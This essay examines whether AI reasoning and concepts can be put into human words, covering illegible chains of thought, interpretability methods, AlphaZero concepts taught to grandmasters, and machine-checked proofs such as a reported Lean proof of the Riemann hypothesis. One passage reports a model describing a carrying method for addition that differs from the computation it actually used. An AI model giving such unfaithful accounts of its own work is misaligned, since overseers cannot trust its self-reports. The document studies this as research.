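More accurate models tended to write chains that helped less, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate and came first, so strong reasoning doesn't have to be hard to follow. Kimi's chains were long and repetitive, while GPT-OSS-120B's were concise. An expert's notes can likewise be hard for a student to follow even when they contain no strange concepts. The readers here were small language models, and a person might find different chains difficult.

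### Compression, drift, residue or new content

Text that people can't read has at least four possible explanations. A model may be compressing ordinary content to save space. Its use of words may have drifted because nothing corrected it. The text may be useless residue. Or it may express something that human language has no words for, and only this would make it untranslatable.

Compression explains the codes for treating the alien, since they appeared when space was short and the same models wrote English when it wasn't. It explains some chains of thought less well. DeepSeek's V3.2, whose training penalised long chains, shortens "Dog" to "Dg" in a puzzle about animals, although "Dog" is one token for the model and "Dg" is two. One passage of 92 tokens would have taken only 89 with the words written out in full. The model seems to be imitating the notes of people in a hurry, who save keystrokes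 rather than tokens. Chinese phrases in chains of thought also sometimes contain a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically.

A machine's language can drift even when the change brings no advantage. Human slang drifts too, but people who drift too far get puzzled looks. A model gets no such feedback on its chain of thought unless its developers provide it. DeepSeek did this with R1 by adding a reward for keeping to one language, and reported a drop in performance, which the reward may have caused.

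Meaningless words can persist in a model's reasoning because, when the model answers correctly, training may reinforce everything it wrote beforehand, including words that contributed nothing. Such words could also help indirectly, because the network does another round of computation for each token it writes, in which case any other words would work as well.

An experimenter could distinguish the four explanations by replacing an illegible passage and letting the model continue to its answer. One replacement would be random words of the same length. The other would be the best plain-English version that people could write. The explanations predict different results:

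| Explanation | Effect of random words | Effect of plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | More wrong answers | No change, but longer text |
| Drift | More wrong answers | No change, at similar length |
| Useless residue | No change | No change |
| New content | More wrong answers | More wrong answers |

Either replacement might lower a model's performance just because the model would not have written that text. The experimenter would therefore need to make the same replacements in readable passages and measure how much performance drops. The plain-English version might also fail because the translators missed something ordinary. The case for new content would be much stronger if the same strange term appeared in many problems, helped with all of them, and also helped a second model that had learned it only from examples.

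No published work on chains of thought comes close to this. Jose removed illegible text without replacing it, so his experiment can't show whether that text carried information or was residue that provided extra computation. He found that illegible chains were no more accurate, which is some evidence against new content. Most of the passages that people have explained were shorthand, another human language or familiar words used in unfamiliar ways.

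### Reasoning without words

A model could also do more of its reasoning in activations and write less of it down. Each time a model writes a token, it reduces thousands of activations to a single choice. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each take up 64,000 bits, although much of this may not be useful.

Hao and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this bottleneck with a method called Coconut. During the reasoning stage, the model uses the activations from its last layer directly as its next input, instead of choosing a word. The researchers started with a model that wrote out its steps, and gradually replaced the written steps with activations. The resulting model solved about 97 per cent of logic puzzles that required planning, compared with 78 per cent for a written chain of thought. On school mathematics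 it solved about 34 per cent, compared with 43 per cent.

In one of their examples, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in total. It can first multiply 3 by 60 to get 180 metres per session, or first multiply 3 by 3 to get 9 sprints. The researchers found both "180" and "9" among the words that the first list of activations most resembled. The model seemed to be keeping both routes open in a single step. An English sentence can describe this, although no single number in a written chain of reasoning can keep both routes open.

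Coconut used GPT-2, a small and already old model. Geiping and colleagues (2025) later trained a larger one, with 3.5 billion weights, that can run the same group of layers many times before it chooses each word. But this kind of reasoning has not replaced written chains of thought. All 12 of the open models that Roytburg and colleagues tested in 2026 still reason in text. Their study left out models such as GPT-5 because the companies release only summaries of the reasoning. Training is one obstacle, because a computer can process all the words of a written example at the same time but has to compute each list of activations before it can start on the next.

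Reasoning in text and reasoning in a model's activations differ in degree, because even a model that writes out every step does a great deal of computation between one word and the next. If the share of reasoning done between words grows, readers will have less text to follow and will have to start from the activations.

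## Interpretability as translation

Anyone who has to start from a network's activations can observe much more than Davidson's radical interpreter, who only watches and listens. Researchers can record every number the network computes, run the same input again with one number changed, and compare the results, which no linguist could do with a speaker. The chemists who couldn't tell from the machine's reports what "K" meant could examine the machine's activations. But they would find only lists of numbers, and somebody would still have to say in words what the numbers represent.

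### Probes, features and interventions

Probes, which picked out concepts such as king safety from AlphaZero's activations, also work on language models. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used them on a small model that they had trained on games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board. The model received each game only as a list of squares, yet the probes could recover from its activations which squares held a black disc, a white disc or no disc.

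Li's team trained these probes to classify discs as black or white, and used small neural networks because simple weighted sums of the activations did badly. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that weighted sums worked well for classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model has to predict both players' moves, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful categories for the task than "black" and "white".

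*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), describes how researchers intervene on a network to check whether it uses the information that a probe finds. Li's team altered the activations of a model trained on Othello moves so that they represented a white disc on a square that had held a black one. The model then predicted moves that suited the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the information.

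A sparse autoencoder is a second network that produces its own list of candidate concepts, called features, so nobody has to name a concept in advance, as they do with a probe. Each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. The autoencoder learns a very long list of directions and describes each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has learned three directions. The direction (1, 0) is active in text about bridges, (0, 1) in text about fog, and (1, 1) in text about San Francisco. If the activations are (2, 2), they could be twice "bridge" plus twice "fog", or twice "San Francisco". The autoencoder gives the second description because its training penalises using more directions than necessary. Both descriptions fit the activations exactly, so preferring the shorter one rests on an assumption about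 how the network works.

In 2024 Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about a hundred features were active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified this feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Chalmers notes that Claude did the interpreting.

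An intervention like this shows that the label is roughly right, but not that it is exact. The Golden Gate feature also responds to some other bridges. Another feature, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers objects that people can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, so the label may describe the model's behaviour rather than anything it represents. In both cases someone looked at the inputs that activated a feature and chose the English expression that fitted best. One will nearly always fit better than the others, even if none fits well.

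The features nobody could label may be by-products of the autoencoder rather than concepts that humans lack. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the random starting weights, and found that in a large autoencoder only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. A feature that disappears when someone repeats the training is a poor candidate for one of the network's own concepts.

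### An interpreter who can see inside

David Lewis, who devised the signalling game, wrote a reply to Davidson in 1974 that comes closer to what these researchers do. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted the answer expressed both in Karl's language and in ours. Nobody could know all this about a real person, but Chalmers points out that we can come close with an AI system, since its weights, activations, inputs and outputs are all available. He calls the task computational interpretation.

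Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". He therefore wants to identify propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "sample 7 is K", and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it. When a feature for K is active, the machine chemist might be classifying a sample, planning to make a K material, or working out what would follow if a sample were K. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows "generalised" attitudes that even a thermostat could have, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature.

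Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a system that would list a machine's attitudes as they occur. An entry might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen. Existing methods do only part of this. For example, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify the names and countries in a short text and match them, so the researchers could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But the researchers had to decide in advance to look for names and countries. Chalmers expects the full project to take decades.

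Theories of what mental states represent mostly rely on two principles, which Chalmers calls information and use. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, which a probe measures. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do, which an intervention tests. The two principles can give different answers. In a 2022 experiment, Meng and colleagues found the part of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it so that the model wrote "Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when later researchers started from Rome and asked for its tower, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. One could say that the model now believed the tower was in Rome but failed to draw an obvious conclusion, or that it had only acquired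 a habit about the words "Eiffel Tower". Choosing between these descriptions is like deciding whether the friend who said "yawl" had misjudged the mast or used the word differently.

An interpreter who can see inside the speaker still needs the principle of charity. To train a probe for "black disc on e4", a researcher sorts the activations by whether there really was a black disc on e4. This works only if the network represents the board correctly most of the time. With "K", however, the chemists know which samples are K only from the machine's own labels.

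Chalmers accepts that a machine might have attitudes to propositions that our language cannot express, and says that a log would then need new notation, which might still capture them imperfectly. For the machine chemist, the log might include the entry "Judges: sample 7 is K". The chemists would then know that the machine was making a judgement and not just printing a mark, but they would still depend on the machine for the meaning of "K".

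### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have completely worked out how a few very small networks compute their answers. The best-known case is a network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues described in 2023. It adds whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. Much later in training, it began to get the other pairs right too. The researchers wanted to know what it had learned.

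They found that the network's representation of each number rose and fell in regular waves as the number increased. The waves are the coordinates of a point that moves *k* steps round the 113-hour clock each time the number *a* increases by one. The point's angle is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and its coordinates are cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

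To add *a* and *b*, the network multiplied these numbers together and combined the products, in effect using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

These give the position on the circle of the sum. The network then scored every possible answer *c* by how closely its position matched, using a third identity:

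cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower for every other number.

One circle would be enough in theory, but the right answer might barely outscore a wrong one. With *k* = 1, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. With the network's five values of *k*, and each circle counting equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2, because only the right answer scores high on every circle. The network weights the circles differently, but the effect is the same.

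The researchers had several kinds of evidence for this account. They found the waves in the network's activations and the same five frequencies in its weights, and a formula built from the cosines reproduced most of the variation in its scores. When they removed one of the five frequencies, the network did worse, but when they removed every frequency outside those five, it did slightly better.

Nobody designed this method, and no one adds like this in their head or on paper. The network's activations would have looked like noise to someone who didn't know what to look for. But a reader who remembers some trigonometry can follow each step and could carry out the procedure with a calculator. A machine's way of reasoning can therefore be unfamiliar to humans and still be translatable.

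But the case was unusually easy. The network had a single layer and a single task, and the researchers knew every right answer. They also already had the mathematics they needed, because mathematicians have used sums of waves to analyse repeating patterns since Joseph Fourier's work in the early nineteenth century. Without it, they might have noticed the regularity but been unable to describe it, and the chemists may be in that position with K.

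Even for networks this small, researchers have disagreed about the right description. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the account to networks that learn other operations, such as combining two ways of reordering five objects. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on the same kind of task and described them as using a different method. Wu and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. This was an ordinary scientific disagreement that further experiments could help settle, not an example of Quine's indeterminacy. But it shows that researchers can have full access to a network without fully understanding it.

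### What a model can put into words

Larger models also add in unfamiliar ways. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

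The model had probably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and had separately learned to add by practising text prediction. It described a correct method of addition, but not the one it had just used. An interpreter therefore can't find out what a machine's internal states mean just by asking it.

Models can report some of their internal states. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) study verbalizable representations, which are those a model can put into words. In an earlier experiment, Lindsey (2025) added the activations for a concept to a model during an unrelated task and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey knew which concept he had added, so he could check the model's reports independently.

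People may find it easy to describe a representation that the model itself can't put into words. One English sentence can describe the two routes to 95, although the model left them out of its own explanation. Similarly, if the machine chemist couldn't say what it meant by "K", that would be weak evidence that nobody could.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should stop trying to fit machine concepts into human words. It assumes that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so that even a machine's notion of good code differs from ours. It therefore treats interpretability as a communication problem, the kind people usually solve by inventing words. Chess players, for example, have the words "fork" and "pin" because describing these tactics in full each time would be tedious.

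A useful new word leaves out most of the detail but keeps enough to be informative. A word such as "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little, while a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply. Hewitt and colleagues compare an exact account of a network's circuits to the word for the chairs. They also think a new word can protect researchers from their own expectations. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a unit that seemed to track whether a product review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". With a new name, researchers would be less likely to assume that the machine's concept matched the human one.

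One objection is that we don't need new words, since we can always describe a new concept at greater length with existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions make communication difficult. If we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one, it would be even harder to talk about a houseboat. This is a good argument for inventing words, but it doesn't support their paper's title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary". If a long description is enough, the concept is translatable, and a new word is only a convenience.

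They also quote Wittgenstein's line that the limits of his language are the limits of his world. The line comes from his first book, the *Tractatus*, and doesn't imply that a new word extends anyone's language. By the standards of his later work, people would also have to learn how to use the word.

#### Training a word into a model

Hewitt and colleagues also showed how to teach a model a new word. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and the network receives this list when the token appears. The researchers added one new token with its own embedding. They then wrote prompts containing the new word and paired each prompt with a response to prefer and one to avoid. Training made the preferred responses more likely by adjusting only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

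In two of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the new word stood for something people wanted from the model, Google's Gemma. One word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model never met these requirements on the test questions, but with the new word it often did. The other word was meant to produce varied answers, and they tested it with a game in which the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20 per cent even after a hundred tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

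Only one experiment translated from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The word therefore meant something like "good by Gemma's standards". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, saying that dangerous ingredients could cause harm. Its lowest-scoring answers often included refusals. On average, Gemma scored the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

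This is a clever way to find out about a model's preferences, and the word even worked when combined with "not", a pairing that didn't appear in training. But the researchers learned that Gemma has a preference for rich language and against refusals, which is easy to express in English. Existing vocabulary can describe the concepts behind all three words.

In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt's group trained more new words for qualities such as flattery and brevity, and asked the model to explain each one. They tested each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether the answers changed in the same way. Some explanations contained what the researchers called machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have the same effect on the model. Gemma's output included "lack" as a synonym for the word for very short answers. Asking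 for "a lack answer" produced shorter answers from both Gemma and Gemini, a different Google model.

"Lack" is a better example of a machine's own usage than anything in the first paper, since nobody chose the word and two models responded to it in the same way. But a person can learn this use of "lack" from a single sentence. The method could be a good way to study "K". The chemists could train a word on pairs of K and not-K samples and test each definition the model proposed. If every definition failed and the word kept working, they would have isolated the concept without understanding it.

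### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

People can also learn a concept from examples, without a definition, as Kuhn's physics students do. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not have.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and judging them with a network. The researchers took positions in which two late versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves, because the choice there probably depended on something the program had learned late. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others it had considered and rejected. They looked for a weighted sum of the network's activations, using as few units as possible, that was higher at every step of the preferred continuation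 than in the rejected ones (or always lower, if the plan was to avoid something). They treated each such sum as a candidate concept.

They then tested whether they could teach each candidate concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions where the concept mattered. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts they kept, the student learned more from the concept's own positions than from the random ones.

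This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues connect the figure with their choice of a student that did not already know the concept, so it doesn't show that 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. But this stage would also have removed any concept that the student really couldn't learn. Schut and colleagues designed the study to find concepts that people could learn, so it can't establish whether there are others that they couldn't.

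The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct it more accurately than the human ones. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every thousand candidates. However, the filter only measures what occurs in human games, and a player might know an idea she rarely has the chance to use.

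#### Before and after

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of them among the best in the world. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four positions per concept at every stage. They first looked for the best move in each position without help. Then they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of correct moves:

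| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four grandmasters together found 13 of 52 moves before studying AlphaZero's positions and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, but the fourth by only one move. The positions in the last stage may also have been easier, and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions. The players may therefore have learned something about AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to switch from one side of the board to the other, rather than the particular concepts. The researchers controlled for this with the student network but not with the grandmasters.

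The players' comments give better evidence that they understood something. In one position, the natural move was to bring a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked from another square, which invited Black to drive the bishop away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. One grandmaster had chosen the natural move, but after seeing AlphaZero's, explained that it was clever because it provoked the pawn, which became "a hook" for White's own pawns to attack. On new positions for this concept, the same player went from zero out of four to two out of four.

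Finding a move by copying a pattern is like sorting samples with the handheld detector. Explaining what the move achieves, and what would go wrong without it, is much closer to understanding. The grandmaster gave such an explanation in words that chess players already use. But neither the players nor the researchers defined a concept in a way that covered all its positions, so it isn't clear that the player's understanding matched the weighted sum in the network.

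Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before any teaching, but afterwards missed its move in a new position for the same concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. The player rejected the right move because Black had a reply that kept the extra material, but in AlphaZero's evaluation that reply left Black's rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and people often differ less in their ideas than in when they apply them. Human players learn rules such as bringing the king to safety early, and may not consider plans that break them. If this is right, many of the "new" concepts are unfamiliar uses of old ones, which would explain why grandmasters could learn some of them from four examples.

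Been Kim, a co-author of both the chess study and the paper on new words, has since been cautious about applying this to science. According to 72news.ru, a Russian news site summarising an excerpt from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, Kim accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. She also doubts that a scientist would be satisfied with solving problems by a method they couldn't explain to colleagues. Unlike a grandmaster, who only has to find the move, a chemist who could recognise K by eye would still have to persuade a journal's reviewers.

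### Whether the mechanism would give the meaning

Even if researchers could one day explain every step by which the machine chemist applies "K", as they can for the network that adds, they might still not know what "K" means.

The adding network suggests that they might not. It receives 113 symbols, which we take to be numbers because the researchers used them as numbers. But the same weights would predict equally well where a wheel with 113 teeth stops after two turns. Nothing inside the network makes it about numbers rather than wheels. Jerry Fodor similarly suggested in 1978 that a computer simulating the Six-Day War and another playing chess might go through exactly the same internal steps. Chalmers discusses the general view behind such cases, called externalism, which is that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, as in Putnam's example of "water".

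The chemists can easily supply what is missing here. They know that one of the machine's inputs comes from a balance and another from a furnace, because people connected them. Chalmers thinks that if we had a complete theory of what makes a state represent something, we could use it to work out a machine's attitudes from the facts about the machine and its environment. He admits that nobody has such a theory. He also thinks that part of a state's content depends only on what is inside the system, and that this part is enough for many purposes. Someone who knew only the internal part of our concept of water could still translate "water" as "the clear liquid around here".

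A more serious objection comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. A machine's mechanism determines how it will use a word, but whether that use is correct depends on what the word means. If a worn sensor makes the machine apply the label K to an ordinary glass, a full account of the mechanism includes the worn sensor and predicts the label, but doesn't show that the label is a mistake. To know that, we have to know what the machine is supposed to be doing, and for Wittgenstein this depends on a practice of using and correcting the word, not on anything hidden inside a speaker.

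But the chemists can study that practice too. If the machine repeats its measurements, withdraws the label when the results disagree, and replaces the worn sensor, it treats the first label as a mistake. Kripke would ask what makes the corrections correct, but the same question arises about human chemists, and they still mean something by "glass". By studying both the mechanism and the practice, the chemists could probably learn as much about what "K" means as anyone could know about a word, though they might still not know whether the machine was asserting anything or answerable for it.

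Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a full account is enough for a different reason. Researchers already have an exact description of every network, in its weights and the rules for using them, but no one regards this as understanding. They add that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about three hundred nerve cells, and still can't explain how it works. The worm is an imperfect comparison, because a wiring diagram leaves out how strong the connections are and what the cells are doing, while researchers can measure both in an artificial network. But the point about weights is right, as the example of the chemist with the forty thousand weights for K shows. A shorter description would be more useful to her, even though it would get some samples wrong.

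## Proofs and designs that can be checked but not followed

A chemist with all the weights for K could check every multiplication and still not see what K materials have in common. Mathematicians have had a similar problem since 1976, when Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer.

### The four-colour theorem

Their proof starts by assuming that some maps need five colours, and considers one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer. If a country in this smallest map had only three neighbours, we could leave it blank, colour the rest with four colours, and then fill in the blank, since the neighbours use at most three of the four. The map would not need five colours after all, so none of its countries can have only three neighbours.

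Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show, by much longer versions of the reasoning above, that such a map can't contain any of them, so no map needs five colours. The computer ran for about 1,200 hours, and nobody has repeated all its work by hand.

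In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem has changed what they mean by "proof". Wittgenstein had written that a proof must be surveyable, and Tymoczko agreed that mathematicians had always expected to be able to go through a proof and see that its conclusion follows. Part of the four-colour proof is missing, and our reason for believing that part exists is that a reliable machine ran a program successfully. Tymoczko considered running the program a kind of experiment. In his view, mathematicians now know a theorem partly by experience, as physicists know that copper conducts electricity.

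Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first the others check Simon's proofs. Later the proofs become too long for them to check, and Simon just tells them he has verified a result. The Martians are so impressed by his record that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Most of us would think they had started to rely on authority instead of proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

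Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. To Teller, a proof too long to survey is still a proof, and computers only give us a new way to check it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected in the same year that ordinary proofs also depend on experience. A mathematician who relies on a long hand calculation has to trust that whoever did it made no mistakes.

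These replies are a good defence of the theorem, but they leave out the understanding that surveying a proof used to provide. A reader who works through a proof can learn that the theorem is true and often also why. A computer can check the proof for her without explaining anything. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy had really been about this missing explanation. In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", he wrote that few people doubted the four-colour theorem, but that they still wanted to understand it.

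### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* dates the formal verification of the four-colour theorem to 2005. In formal verification, a second program checks every logical step. Lean is the best-known language for this today. A mathematician writes definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules.

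Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses a simple example in his slides. Call a number *n* odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The square of an odd number is then odd, because

(2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1,

and 2*k*² + 2*k* is the whole number that the definition asks for.

Suppose the mathematician mistypes the definition and calls *n* odd if *n* = 2*k*. She can still prove that the square of every "odd" number is "odd", because (2*k*)² = 2(2*k*²). Lean will accept the proof because every step is correct, but the theorem is about even numbers. People have to check that a definition matches what they meant, because Lean only checks what follows from it.

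Lean itself can contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in versions up to 4.33.1 let a bogus proof appear correct. Programmers have since fixed the bug. To guard against such errors, people run the same proof through several kernels written in different programming languages, because two versions are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

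Mathematicians used Lean to check human proofs before machines began to produce their own. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, finished a proof so complicated that he wasn't certain it was right and doubted he could rebuild it in his head. He asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, whether it could be put into Lean (Quanta Magazine, 2021). So a proof can be almost too complex to grasp as a whole, even for the person who found it.

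### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + ... to nearly all complex numbers *s*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of this function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard smooth estimate. Up to a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, which is wrong by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to.

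*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the Riemann hypothesis is stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The statement, only a few lines long, is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no true value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an artificial one. A reader needs to understand details like this to know what the statement means, but she doesn't need to understand any proof of it.

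On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them might make no sense.

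The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. The statement expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct and gives four reasons. Experts had vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code exactly matched Mathlib's version. Several kernels had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, which is to assume the result somewhere in the code.

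Passing the checkers is much better evidence than someone's word. Nobody has to trust Claude or Alpöge, because the checkers would reject a false step whoever wrote it. Readers still have to trust the checkers and their own reading of a few lines of definitions.

#### Seventeen million lines

At ten seconds a line, reading the proof once would take about 47,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work, and by the end the reader would have forgotten the beginning. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports times of about 3 and 28 minutes for two independent checkers.

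But the length of a Lean proof isn't a measure of how hard its ideas are. Earlier in 2026, Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s in two papers that specialists have studied ever since. Buzzard, who had been leading a human project to prove the theorem in Lean, said that we learned nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The machine version was nearly as long as the Riemann proof, even though people already understood the theorem.

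The Riemann proof was also far longer than necessary. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues released a version cut to 76,000 lines with Claude's help. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 211 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. They also released a version meant to be easier to read that is about four times as long, so shortening a proof doesn't always make it easier to follow.

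#### What people have understood so far

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for the related problem of showing that certain equations have few solutions. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution, as (*x* − 3)¹⁰ is zero ten times over at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most ten solutions.

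Stepanov's argument uses derivatives to show that the zeros are repeated, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude replaced this part with a long chain of theta lifts, transformations number theorists already use to turn one kind of function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. He expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

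Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot themselves be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number between −999 and 999 that is divisible by 1,000 must be zero.

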